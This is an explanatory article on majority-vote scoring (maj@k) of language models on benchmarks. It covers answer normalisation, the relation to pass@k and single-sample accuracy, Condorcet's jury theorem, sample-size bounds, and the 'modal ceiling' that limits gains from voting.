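# Majority voting over repeated samples (maj@k) in AI evaluation: how it raises scores and where the gains stop

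## What maj@k is and how it is computed

Majority voting over repeated samples is a way of scoring a language model on a test. The evaluator asks the model each question several times and grades only the most common final answer. The score is called maj@k, where k is the number of answers per question, so maj@16 is the accuracy of the most common of 16 answers. It is often higher than the same model's accuracy with a single answer.

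The test is usually a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with an answer key. A language model writes its reply in tokens (words or pieces of words). At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it picks one. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and the resulting reply is called a sampled answer. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. A high temperature flattens the probabilities, so unlikely tokens turn up more often, and a low one sharpens them. The same question can therefore get a different reply each time the model is sampled. Greedy decoding involves no random draw, but Verma (2026) shows in *Inference for Reasoning Models* that it does not guarantee identical text from run to run.

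Majority voting is normally used with chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer. Only the final answers are counted, so two replies that reach the same number by different reasoning are votes for the same answer. Replies that start the same way but reach different numbers because of an arithmetic error are votes for different answers.

### From ten replies to one score

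One question in GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics, is about the distance between two stops on a 60-mile bicycle trip. The first stop is after 20 miles and the second is 15 miles before the end, so the answer is 25 miles. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) shows replies to this question from Google's model PaLM-540B. The greedy reply subtracted 20 from 60 but left out the last 15 miles, giving 40. Two sampled replies reached 25 by different routes.

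To score such a question by vote, an evaluator does the following:

1. Fix the prompt, the temperature and the other settings, including the maximum length of a reply.
2. Draw k replies independently.
3. Extract the final answer from each reply.
4. Normalise the answers, so that different ways of writing the same answer count as one.
5. Count them and take the answer with the most votes, breaking any tie at random. A reply with no readable answer usually casts no vote.
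6. Compare that one answer with the key. The question scores 1 or 0, and maj@k is the average over all questions.

If a₁, …, a_k are the normalised answers, the vote returns the answer a that maximises the number of i with a_i = a. The answer key is used only in the last step, to grade that answer.

Suppose ten replies to Henry's question give these final answers: 25, 40, 25 miles, 45, 40, 25, 35, 40, 45 and 25.0. These answers are invented, though 40 is a mistake PaLM really made. The wrong answers are all easy to reach, since 60 minus 15 is 45 and 20 plus 15 is 35. After normalisation, 25 has four votes, 40 has three, 45 has two and 35 has one. The correct answer, 25, wins the vote, so the question scores 1.

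That result depended on normalisation. A program that compared the answers character by character would count only two votes for "25", with one each for "25 miles" and "25.0", so "40" would win with three. When an evaluator marks a single answer, failing to recognise equivalent forms matters only if that answer is correct but oddly written. In a vote, it can also split the support for the correct answer and let a wrong one win.

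Evaluators therefore standardise answers before comparing them. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, stripped units and formatting from each answer, then used a computer algebra library to recognise equal expressions such as 1/√3 and √3/3. The algebra check alone added about one percentage point to their scores on MATH, a benchmark of secondary-school mathematics problems. Some answers are ambiguous, however. Inspect, an evaluation tool from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), removes currency signs and thousands separators before it compares numbers, but it keeps the percent sign because 60% could mean 60 or 0.6, according to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer* page.

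Extraction can move a score much further than that. Verma applied three extraction rules to the same set of GSM8K replies from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Accuracy was 90.37% when the rule took the last number in the reply and 54.59% under the worst of the three. Those were single greedy answers, but voted scores are just as sensitive to extraction. Gui, Chen and Shen (2026), in *Which Answers Agree?*, re-scored stored replies from another small model on 500 MATH problems. Voted accuracy was 54.92% when a mathematical parser read the replies. It fell to 37.36% when they kept only the last boxed expression, a rule that left more than a third of the replies without a usable answer. The length limit in step 1 can have an even larger effect. In Verma's tests, Qwen3-8B scored 0.08% on GSM8K with a limit of eight tokens per reply and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024. None of these differences comes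 from voting, but any of them could be mistaken for a gain from voting if the two scores came from different pipelines.

Despite its name, majority voting is a plurality rule, so four votes out of ten can be enough to win. *Reasoning with Continuous Latent Diffusion* (2026) notes that its vote does not need more than half of the samples to agree. Some software uses the name differently. The evaluation package Scorio has a function called maj_at_k that computes the probability that more than half of the k selected answers are correct. Inspect offers options named "mode" and "majority" for combining repeated runs, and according to UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* page these combine the scores (right or wrong), not the answers. Six of Henry's ten answers are wrong, so all three of these functions would record a failure where maj@10 records a success. Across 104 pairings of a model with a task, Gui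 and colleagues found that the plurality vote scored a median of 5.78 percentage points above the share of questions on which more than half of the answers were right.

### Three numbers from the same ten answers

Single-sample accuracy is the chance that one sampled answer is correct, averaged over the questions. For Henry's question it is 4/10, or 0.40. Papers also call it pass@1, or avg@k when they estimate it from k samples.

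Coverage, usually written pass@k, is the share of questions on which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the standard way to estimate it. If an evaluator has n answers to a question and c of them are correct, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the chance that a random set of k answers contains no correct one. Chen and colleagues describe the result as the best of k samples, as picked by an oracle that already knows which ones pass.

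The same method works for maj@k when the evaluator has more than k answers. The evaluator takes the vote in every possible set of k answers and averages the results, counting a t-way tie that includes the correct answer as 1/t. With k = 3, Henry's ten answers form 120 sets. The correct answer, 25, appears at least twice in 40 of them and wins. In another 44 it appears once beside two different wrong answers, and this three-way tie counts as one third. In the remaining 36 it loses or does not appear. This makes maj@3 equal to (40 + 44/3)/120, or about 0.46.

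| k | Single-sample accuracy | maj@k | Coverage (pass@k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With one answer there is no vote, so all three scores are equal. A second answer doesn't raise maj@k, because two answers either agree or tie, but it raises coverage to two thirds. The ten answers here form only one set of ten, so the maj@10 of 1.00 in the bottom row describes only these answers. In a new set of ten, 40 might well get the most votes.

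Changing one sample is enough to make the vote and coverage differ at k = 10 as well. If one of the 25s becomes a 40, single-sample accuracy drops to 0.30, and maj@10 falls to 0 because 40 now leads by four votes to three. Coverage stays at 1 because the correct answer still appears three times. Computing coverage involves checking the samples against the answer key, whereas the vote has to select one answer without it.

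A log that records only whether each reply was right or wrong is not enough to compute maj@k, because the result also depends on how often the wrong answers agree. Gui and colleagues give a case with 20 stored answers, eight of them correct, where each vote uses nine of the 20. If the 12 wrong answers are all the same, the vote is right 20.5% of the time. If they all differ, it is right 97.8% of the time. Single-sample accuracy and coverage are the same in both cases.

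On a whole benchmark, the vote's score usually falls between the other two. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, sampled 16 responses to each of 150 competition problems from 2025 and 2026, using three open reasoning models. The vote was right in 78.4% of cases, and at least one of the 16 responses was correct in 87.7%. When the vote was wrong, the sample still included the correct answer 43% of the time.

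### Where the method came from

Repeated sampling entered evaluation through programming, where a computer can check each attempt by running tests. Codex, the OpenAI model that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021, solved 28.8% of their problems with one sample each and 70.2% when a problem counted as solved if any of 100 samples passed. But they noted that a user who wants one piece of code often has no tests to choose it with, so they also tried returning the sample with the highest average log-probability per token. With this method, a further-trained version of Codex solved 44.5% of the problems, compared with 37.7% from a single sample and 77.5% when any of 100 samples could pass, so the method missed most of the gain available from the extra samples.

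A programming contest falls between these two situations, since a contestant may submit a few attempts but not hundreds. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi et al., 2022) uses n@k for this case, meaning the share of problems solved when the system draws k samples and submits n of them. Coverage is k@k, the upper bound, where the system submits every sample.

Mathematics questions come without tests, but they have short final answers that a program can compare. Wang and colleagues used this in a method they called self-consistency, which samples many replies to a question and takes the most common answer. They hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning, however different, tend to reach the same answer, while mistakes lead to many different ones. They tested the method on four language models and a range of arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic tasks, drawing 40 replies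 per question and averaging the results over ten runs. They compared it with a single greedy answer from the same chain-of-thought prompt. The method needs no training or second model, but it requires answers that can match exactly, so it does not carry over directly to essays or open-ended advice.

Weighting each of PaLM-540B's answers by its length-adjusted probability did no better than counting them, scoring 74.1% on GSM8K against 74.4% for the plain count. The model assigned similar probabilities to correct and incorrect replies, so the weights carried almost no information. The gain from voting also depends on how the answers are generated. LaMDA-137B, an older Google model, scored 17.1% on GSM8K under greedy decoding. Voting over greedy answers to 40 reorderings of the prompt's examples raised the score to 19.2%, while voting over 40 sampled replies to one prompt raised it to 27.7%.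 Most of the gain seems to come from varied reasoning, and reordering the examples adds little variety.

The notation came later in 2022 with Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google had trained further on mathematical and scientific text. Lewkowycz and colleagues adapted the contest notation and wrote maj1@k for the accuracy of the most common answer among k samples. They also reported maj5@k, which gives credit if any of the five most common answers is correct. Maj@k is maj1@k with the 1 dropped. Majority voting raised the largest Minerva model's accuracy from 33.6% to 50.3% on MATH with 64 samples, and from 58.8% to 78.5% on GSM8K with 40.

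Lewkowycz and colleagues found that the vote reached 97% of its large-k accuracy by k = 64 on MATH and by k = 16 on GSM8K, while coverage kept rising. They were cautious about the rise in coverage because their grader checked only final answers, and a sample can reach the right number through bad reasoning. For their middle-sized model, with 62 billion parameters, coverage at 256 samples was 84.5%. Among problems that the vote missed and exactly one sample got right, they estimated that about 30% of the correct answers were false positives of this kind. A wrong argument that gives the right number once in 256 tries will not win a vote, which was part of their reason for preferring maj1@k as a headline score.

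Both papers measure the gain from voting against a greedy answer, which is not the same as one of the sampled answers used in the vote. Lewkowycz and colleagues report that the 62-billion-parameter Minerva scores 26.5% on MATH with greedy decoding, 21.8% with one answer sampled at the temperature used for voting, and 42.0% with voting. Voting therefore gains 15.5 points over greedy decoding and 20.2 points over single-sample accuracy. Both comparisons are fair, but they answer different questions, and a reader who sees only "improvement from voting" cannot tell which one is meant.

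### Three results from the same procedure

The improvements in 2022 were large enough to make voting standard practice, but the tables of Wang and colleagues already included very different results.

| Model | Task | Greedy answer | Vote over 40 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM-540B | GSM8K | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| code-davinci-002 | Coinflip | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| UL2-20B | Coinflip | 50.4% | 50.5% |

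Coinflip asks whether a coin that starts heads up is still heads up after a series of flips. OpenAI's code-davinci-002 scored about 99% without majority voting, and voting raised its score by half a point. UL2-20B, a smaller Google model, scored about 50% with or without voting, which is no better than guessing because the question has two possible answers.

The starting score alone is not a reliable guide to how much voting will help. LaMDA-137B scored 17.7% on AQuA, a set of algebra questions with five options each, which is slightly worse than guessing. Voting raised its score to 26.8%. On a task that asks for the last letters of four words joined together, the same model scored 8.2% both with and without voting, though it had plenty of room to improve.

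A benchmark can move to a different row of the table as models improve. In 2022, GSM8K was a leading example of the gains from voting, and a model with 540 billion parameters got little more than half of it right in one attempt. Qwen3-8B, with about 8 billion parameters, now scores 93.18% with a single greedy answer in Verma's measurements. Its starting accuracy on GSM8K is therefore much closer to code-davinci-002's on Coinflip.

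Taking a majority vote over 40 sampled replies raised PaLM's score on GSM8K by almost 18 points. The same procedure raised UL2's score on Coinflip by only a tenth of a point, and UL2 still got half the questions wrong.

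## Why a vote can beat a single answer on one question

The simplest case is a question with two possible answers, such as whether the coin in Coinflip is still heads up. Suppose a model answers correctly with probability p each time, and the evaluator takes an odd number of replies so that no tie can occur. With three replies the vote is correct if all three are correct, which has probability p³, or if exactly two are, which can happen in three ways with probability p²(1 − p) each. The total is 3p² − 2p³. For any odd k,

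P(vote correct) = Σ C(k, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(k − j), summed over j from (k + 1)/2 to k.

At p = 0.6, a single answer is right 60% of the time, a vote of three 64.8%, a vote of five 68.3% and a vote of eleven 75.3%. At p = 0.3, voting lowers accuracy from 30% to 21.6% with three answers, 16.3% with five and 7.8% with eleven.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet proved the general result in 1785, in an essay on majority decisions. His jury theorem assumes that one of two options is correct, that the voters decide independently, and that each voter is right with the same probability p. If p is above 1/2, the majority's chance of being correct increases with the size of the jury and approaches 1. The chance decreases toward 0 if p is below 1/2, and stays the same if p is exactly 1/2.

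The reason is easiest to see by adding two votes to an odd number k. They can change the result only if the first k votes split as evenly as possible, with one side ahead by a single vote. If the correct side is one behind, two correct votes rescue it. If it is one ahead, two wrong votes sink it. Subtracting the second probability from the first gives the change in accuracy:

C(k, (k + 1)/2) · [p(1 − p)]^((k + 1)/2) · (2p − 1).

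Every factor in this expression is positive except possibly 2p − 1, so the sign depends only on whether p is above or below 1/2. For k = 3 and p = 0.6, the expression equals about 0.035, the increase from 0.648 to 0.683.

*Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) proves that with two possible answers and random tie-breaking, an even number of votes is exactly as accurate as the odd number before it. On a yes/no question, adding a fourth vote to three therefore doesn't change accuracy, but adding a fourth and a fifth can.

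### More than two possible answers

Most mathematics questions have many possible wrong answers, so the threshold of 1/2 does not apply to them. The correct answer only has to be more common than each wrong answer.

Suppose a model gives the correct answer with probability 0.3 and each of seven wrong answers with probability 0.1. With three replies, the correct answer appears at least twice with probability 0.216, as in the two-answer case. But the vote can now also be right when the correct answer appears only once. The three replies all differ and include the correct answer with probability 0.378, and random tie-breaking picks it a third of the time. This adds 0.126, so the vote is right with probability 0.342. With five replies, the probability rises to 0.434, because two correct votes are often enough when the other three usually go to three different answers.

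Now suppose the model is right more often, with probability 0.4, but it gives the same wrong answer every time it errs. This is Condorcet's case with p below 1/2, so the vote becomes less likely to be right as k grows.

| Replies (k) | Correct 0.3, seven wrong answers at 0.1 each | Correct 0.4, one wrong answer at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 0.342 | 0.352 |
| 5 | 0.434 | 0.317 |
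| 10 | 0.574 | 0.267 |

Of the two questions, voting improves accuracy only on the one where the model's single-sample accuracy is lower. By five replies, majority-vote accuracy is higher on that question than on the other.

The general formula adds up the probabilities of all the ways the votes can fall. If the possible answers have probabilities p₁, …, p_m and answer 1 is correct, then the chance that they receive c₁, …, c_m votes is

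k! / (c₁! · … · c_m!) · p₁^c₁ · … · p_m^c_m.

Summing this over every set of counts in which c₁ is the largest, and weighting a t-way tie by 1/t, gives the probability that the vote is correct. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) gives this sum and notes that it soon becomes too large to compute. With eight possible answers and 40 replies, there are almost 63 million sets of counts. Even without computing the sum, we know that plurality is at least as likely as strict majority to pick the correct answer, because an answer with more than half of the votes also has the most votes. *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025) notes this for independent voters.

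Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, analysed 256 replies from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, to each of 500 MATH problems. The correct answer was the most common one on 45% of the problems, but it had more than half of the votes on only 20%. So on about a quarter of the problems it won without a majority, because the errors were scattered.

Wrong answers can cluster on one option. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model. The 87% describes errors across different models and does not measure how one model's errors are distributed over repeated samples, but those errors could also cluster on an attractive wrong option.

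Correct votes can also split when a question has several valid answers. Unlike "25" and "25 miles", these answers really are different, so normalisation should not merge them. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026), a paper on causal reasoning, works out this case. Suppose 60% of replies are valid but divide equally between two answers, while the other 40% all give the same invalid one. With enough samples, the invalid answer wins because each valid answer gets only about 30% of the vote, even though most replies are valid.

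### The answer that the vote settles on

Under fixed settings, a model gives each possible final answer to a question with some probability. These probabilities form its answer distribution, and the most probable answer is the mode. As the number of samples k grows, the law of large numbers brings each answer's share of the votes close to its probability, so the mode ends up with the most votes. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) prove this for language models in *Inference Scaling Laws*. The vote's accuracy on the question therefore approaches 1 if the mode is correct, 0 if it is wrong, and 1/r if r answers tie for most probable and one of them is correct.

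This is how a vote can raise accuracy without adding new knowledge. In the first example above, a large enough vote raises accuracy from 30% to nearly 100%, while in the second, a large vote lowers it from 40% to nearly zero. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes plurality voting as a "mode amplifier", which fits both cases.

The mode can differ from the answer that greedy decoding gives. A final answer's probability is the total probability of all the lines of reasoning that end in it, but greedy decoding follows only one line. In the bicycle question, suppose, with invented numbers, that one line of reasoning leads to 40 and has probability 0.2, while eight others lead to 25 and have probability 0.05 each. Greedy decoding could follow the line to 40 every time, but 25 has a total probability of 0.4, so it beats 40 in a large vote. Huang,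 Li and colleagues (2025) also note in *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* that a correct mode does not mean greedy decoding will easily find the correct answer.

### How many samples it takes

How quickly the vote converges depends mainly on δ, the gap in probability between the two most probable answers. Wu and colleagues derive the rate by comparing the most probable answer with one other answer at a time.

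We can score each reply +1 if it gives the mode, −1 if it gives the rival and 0 otherwise. The expected score is the mode's probability minus the rival's, which is at least δ. The rival can match or beat the mode only if the k scores add up to zero or less, so that their average is at least δ below its expected value. For independent scores between −1 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality shows that the probability of this is at most exp(−kδ²/2).

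The vote misses the mode only if at least one rival matches or beats it. Adding up the bound over all the rivals gives

P(vote misses the mode) ≤ (|A| − 1) · exp(−kδ²/2),

where |A| is the number of answers that the model could give. Wu and colleagues write |A| for the first factor, and *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) has the slightly tighter |A| − 1. To keep the probability of a miss below ε, it is enough to take

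k ≥ (2/δ²) · ln((|A| − 1)/ε).

The required number of samples grows only logarithmically with the number of rivals, but it is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so halving the gap quadruples it. The table gives the number of samples needed for a 95% chance of returning the mode when there are only two possible answers. The last column, a normal approximation to the binomial formula, shows that Hoeffding's inequality gives more than twice the number needed.

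| Probabilities | Gap δ | Samples by Hoeffding's bound | Samples needed, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.40 | 38 | 15 |
| 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.20 | 150 | 65 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.10 | 600 | 270 |
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 0.02 | 15,000 | 6,800 |

With 39 replies, the chance of a correct answer to a question in the bottom row rises from 51% to only about 55%. Huang and colleagues show that for samples up to about 1/δ², there are answer distributions on which the vote still fails with a probability that does not shrink as the gap δ shrinks. The square therefore comes from deciding by counting, and a better proof could not remove it.

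The gap isn't quite the whole story, because Hoeffding's inequality ignores how often replies give neither of the two leading answers. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* uses a sharper rate. If the mode has probability u and a rival has v, the chance that the rival matches or beats it is at most

[1 − (√u − √v)²]^k.

The gap between the mode and a rival is 0.10 whether their probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45 or 0.12 and 0.02. For a 95% chance that the mode beats that one rival, the sharper bound requires about 600 samples in the first case but only 70 in the second, where the mode is six times as common as its rival. For the earlier example with seven wrong answers at 0.1 each, the same bound guarantees that a vote over 100 replies returns the correct answer at least 97% of the time.

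Because votes can converge slowly, an evaluator may also see a gain from voting on a question where the most likely answer is wrong. Suppose the correct answer has probability 0.30, one wrong answer has 0.35 and seven others have 0.05 each. A vote of three is right 32.1% of the time, slightly more often than a single answer, because voting filters out the rare errors. A vote of 40 is right about 35% of the time. With many more replies, the most likely wrong answer usually wins, and a vote of 1,000 is right only about 2.5% of the time.

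### Whether the samples are independent

All of these results assume that the replies are independent. That is doubtful for jurors, who hear the same lawyers and talk to each other. Repeated samples from one language model seem even less likely to be independent, since they all come from the same weights and training data.

The calculation for a single question only requires the replies to be independent given that question, which statisticians call conditional independence. Once the model, the prompt and the settings are fixed, so is the answer distribution, and each reply is a random draw from it, unaffected by the others. Everything the replies have in common, including any misconception the model learned in training, is already part of that distribution.

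Over a whole benchmark, the same draws look correlated. Suppose half of the questions are easy, with p = 0.9, and half are hard, with p = 0.3. For a question picked at random, the chance that a reply is correct is 0.6. If the first reply is correct, the question is probably an easy one, so the chance that the second is also correct rises to 0.75, even though the first reply did not influence the second. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) describes the same effect for groups of different models, which tend to do well together on easy questions and badly together on hard ones.

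Liu gives the size of this pooled correlation. If Q is the probability of a correct reply on a randomly chosen question, and μ is its average, then the correlation between two replies to the same question is

ρ = Var(Q) / [μ(1 − μ)].

In the example, the correlation is 0.09/0.24, or 0.375. It would be 0 if every question had p = 0.6, and 1 if the model always got 60% of the questions right and always got the other 40% wrong. Single-sample accuracy is 0.6 in all three cases. With two possible answers per question, a vote of three would score 0.648 when the correlation is 0 and 0.6 when it is 1. In the example it would score 0.594, because voting lowers accuracy on the hard questions more than it raises accuracy on the easy ones.

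It is therefore a mistake to put a benchmark's average accuracy into Condorcet's formula. In one of Liu's tests, Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, judged whether a sentence answers a question, with the prompt wording drawn afresh for each call. Its single-sample accuracy was 76.5%. Condorcet's formula at p = 0.765 predicts a gain of 9.5 percentage points from three votes, but the observed gain was 4.65. On the same task, Qwen2.5-7B at a low temperature had a single-sample accuracy of 84.2%. The formula predicts a gain of 9.1 points, but the observed gain was 0.01. The correlation there was almost 0.98, meaning that the model was consistently right on most questions and consistently wrong on nearly all the rest.

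Bay and Yearick measured the two kinds of dependence separately, using five sessions of 256 replies for each of the 500 MATH problems. If replies within a session depended on each other, perhaps because they shared some hidden state of the software, a problem's success rate would vary between sessions by more than chance would explain. They found almost no such extra variation. The correlation within a question was about 0.0007, compared with a pooled correlation of about 0.40. The pooled correlation affects how precisely repeated samples estimate a benchmark score, but almost all of it came from differences in difficulty between problems. The data cover one small model at one temperature, though the result is what the sampling procedure should produce.

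Conditional independence can still fail if the software does something other than draw fresh replies. Liu lists reuse of hidden server state, feedback between calls and correlated random streams as possible causes. He also broke the assumption on purpose with a cache that returned each of three replies three times, so nine votes contained only three separate draws. His method forecasts the gain from voting using two calls per question. Because the first two calls always agreed, it predicted no gain. The accuracy of larger votes differed from that prediction by up to 0.78 percentage points.

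When the software works properly, a vote fails on a question because the model's most likely answer is wrong, not because the draws depend on each other. In the example with 0.4 against 0.6, the draws are independent, and that independence only makes the vote pick the wrong answer more reliably. With 101 replies, it does so about 98% of the time.

Condorcet's premises, that votes are independent and that each is more likely than not to be correct, are hard to satisfy together. On a single question, the draws are independent, but the model may be more likely to give one particular wrong answer than the correct one. Averaged over many questions, the model may well be right more than half the time, but the draws are no longer independent. Juries have the same difficulty when the evidence is misleading. Jurors who judge it independently can each be more likely than not to reach the wrong verdict,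 and adding jurors who hear the same evidence then makes a wrong majority more likely.

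## Why the gain stops: the share of questions whose most common answer is right

With enough samples, a majority vote returns the model's most common answer to a question, whether that answer is right or wrong. The benchmark score is the average result over all the questions. Suppose the model's most common answer is right on 60 questions out of 100. As k grows, the vote's expected score approaches 1 on each of those 60 questions and 0 on each of the other 40, so maj@k approaches 60%.

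In general, if no question has a tie for its most probable answer,

maj@k → (questions whose mode is correct) / (all questions), as k → ∞.

Bay and Yearick call this limit the modal ceiling. It depends on the model, the prompt and the sampling settings, which determine the answer distributions, but not on the number of samples. Wu and colleagues had already proved this limit for whole benchmarks in 2024. The gap between the maj@k score and the ceiling eventually shrinks exponentially with k, although a few questions whose top answers are nearly tied can make the last part of the gap close very slowly.

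The total gain from voting is the ceiling minus the model's single-sample accuracy. Suppose the model in the example is right 70% of the time on the 60 questions and 20% of the time on the other 40, so its single-sample accuracy is 50%. Voting over a very large number of samples adds 18 right answers by eliminating the errors on the 60 questions, but loses the 8 that the model got right by luck on the other 40. The score rises to 60%, a gain of 10 points.

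At any smaller k, part of each change is still to come:

maj@k = modal ceiling − (expected failures on questions with a correct mode) / N + (expected successes on questions with a wrong mode) / N,

where N is the number of questions. If the last term is larger than the one before it, maj@k is above the modal ceiling. Bay and Yearick describe the ceiling as hard, but it is a limit for large k, and a small vote can beat it.

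The modal ceiling lies between two other shares of questions. The lower bound is the share that the model answers correctly more than half the time, because an answer with more than half of the probability is always the mode. The upper bound is the limit of coverage, the share that the model has any chance of answering correctly, because a correct mode has some probability. On questions with two possible answers, the lower bound equals the modal ceiling, but otherwise all three shares can differ widely.

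### How far apart they are in practice

Bay and Yearick sampled 256 replies per MATH problem from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct at temperature 0.8. A single reply was right about 27% of the time. Majority voting reached 45% accuracy by about 64 samples and changed little after that. At least one of the 256 replies was correct on 88% of the problems, but the model was right more than half the time on only 20%.

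The last figure is lower than the model's single-sample accuracy. A rule that required more than half of the votes would therefore end up worse than a single reply, at about 20%, while the plurality vote ends up 18 points better. On a typical problem, two replies agreed only about as often as if the model had picked at random from 13 equally likely answers, so a correct answer could lead with a small share of the votes.

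The share of questions the model solves more than half the time is also easier to predict than the modal ceiling. Bay and Yearick give a normal approximation for this share that uses only single-sample accuracy and the pooled correlation between replies. For this model, with an accuracy of 0.27 and a correlation of 0.40, the approximation gives about 0.21, close to the measured 0.20. No formula using only these two inputs can give the modal ceiling of 0.45, because the ceiling depends on which wrong answers the model gives, which neither input measures.

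The 45% is an estimate of the ceiling, because the most common answer in 256 samples is not always the model's most probable answer. If the two leading answers to a problem have probabilities of 0.10 and 0.09, for example, a vote over 256 samples often picks the second. These errors can raise or lower the estimate, and the flat curve between 64 and 256 samples suggests that they roughly cancel here.

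Bay and Yearick also reanalysed a much larger set of samples from *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), which drew 10,000 replies to each of 128 GSM8K questions.

| Model and benchmark | Samples per question | Single-sample accuracy | Vote at its plateau | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, MATH | 256 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GSM8K | 10,000 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
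| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, GSM8K | 10,000 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

For the 8-billion-parameter model, majority voting levels off 13 points below coverage. The gap is about 17 questions that the model answered correctly at least once in 10,000 attempts but on which it gave a particular wrong answer more often. With only 128 questions, the 0.87 has a margin of error of about six points either way, so it is much more certain that the gap exists than exactly how large it is.

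Newer models also gain little from extra votes. Gui and colleagues tested four configurations of recent reasoning models on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions. Going from 9 votes to 17 raised average accuracy by 0.19 to 0.56 points. Accuracy at 9 votes ranged from 39% to 66%, so all four configurations still had room to improve.

### Why coverage keeps rising

A rare correct answer can count toward coverage but lose the vote on the same samples. Suppose the correct answer to a question has probability 0.05 and the most common wrong answer has 0.20. In 100 replies, the correct answer appears about five times and the wrong one about 20 times. The correct answer has a 99.4% chance of appearing at least once but less than a 1% chance of winning the vote. More samples bring the chance that it appears closer to 100% and the chance that it wins closer to zero.

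Brown and colleagues found the same divergence on 128 MATH problems. As the number of samples per problem increased from 100 to 10,000, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, a gain of about 20 problems. They also tried choosing one answer from the samples by a plain vote and by two methods that used scores from a separate model trained to rate replies. Over the same range, the method that improved most went from 40.50% to 41.41% accuracy, a gain of about one problem.

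Coverage rises for so long because benchmarks mix questions of very different difficulty. If each reply to a question is correct with probability p, coverage on that question is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 0.01 it reaches 63% after 100 samples, but for p = 0.0001 this takes 10,000. Each tenfold increase in k therefore yields correct answers on a harder set of questions. Bay and Yearick show that if success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1, the share of questions still without a correct answer shrinks in proportion to k^(−a), where a is small if the benchmark has many very hard questions. With a = 0.5, each halving of that share takes four times as many samples.

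If these rare correct answers are mostly lucky guesses rather than the result of correct reasoning, the gap between coverage and the vote is weak evidence of what the model can do. Pythia-160M, a very small model, was right on only 0.27% of attempts at the MATH problems, yet its coverage with 10,000 samples was 57%. Some of that coverage is probably luck, since many MATH answers are small whole numbers and the grader checks only the final answer.

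Brown and colleagues checked the reasoning of a better model on easier questions. They read 105 correct replies from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to GSM8K questions, three for each of 35 questions, and judged the reasoning valid in more than 90% of them. For the five questions the model got right at most 10% of the time, they judged 11 of 15 replies valid and one invalid. The other three were replies to a question whose answer key was wrong.

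Lewkowycz and colleagues estimated a higher false-positive rate for Minerva, about 30%, but only for correct answers that appeared once in 256 samples. An answer that appears once in 10,000 replies is much more likely to be an accident than one that appears in 5% of replies, which can come from a valid method the model uses only occasionally. Fifteen replies on five grade-school questions are too few to show how much of the coverage at 10,000 samples comes from valid reasoning, particularly on MATH.

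With few samples, the gap between coverage and the vote is much smaller. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* reports nine-sample votes on the same 500 MATH problems for OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini and for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A wrong answer won outright on 28.4% of the problems for gpt-4.1-mini and 27.2% for Qwen. For both models, the correct answer appeared but lost on only 6.6% of all problems. On the other 21% or so, which were most of the vote's failures, it never appeared, so coverage missed them too. A cap of 1,024 tokens per reply may account for some of these, since a reply that runs out of space has no final answer to count. With more samples, the correct answer would appear on some of these problems but still lose, adding them to the gap.

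### Why accuracy can rise and then fall

As the number of samples grows, the majority-vote score can rise and then fall, rather than level off. This can happen when accuracy on questions whose most common answer is right has nearly reached 100%, while accuracy on questions whose most common answer is wrong is still falling towards 0%.

Suppose every question on a benchmark has two possible answers, and the model is right with probability 0.9 on the easy 60% of questions and 0.4 on the hard 40%. The modal ceiling is then 0.600, and single-sample accuracy is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.700.

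| k | Vote on easy questions | Vote on hard questions | maj@k | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.400 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 3 | 0.972 | 0.352 | 0.724 | 0.913 |
| 5 | 0.991 | 0.317 | 0.722 | 0.969 |
| 11 | 1.000 | 0.247 | 0.698 | 0.999 |
| 21 | 1.000 | 0.174 | 0.670 | 1.000 |
| Limit | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.600 | 1.000 |

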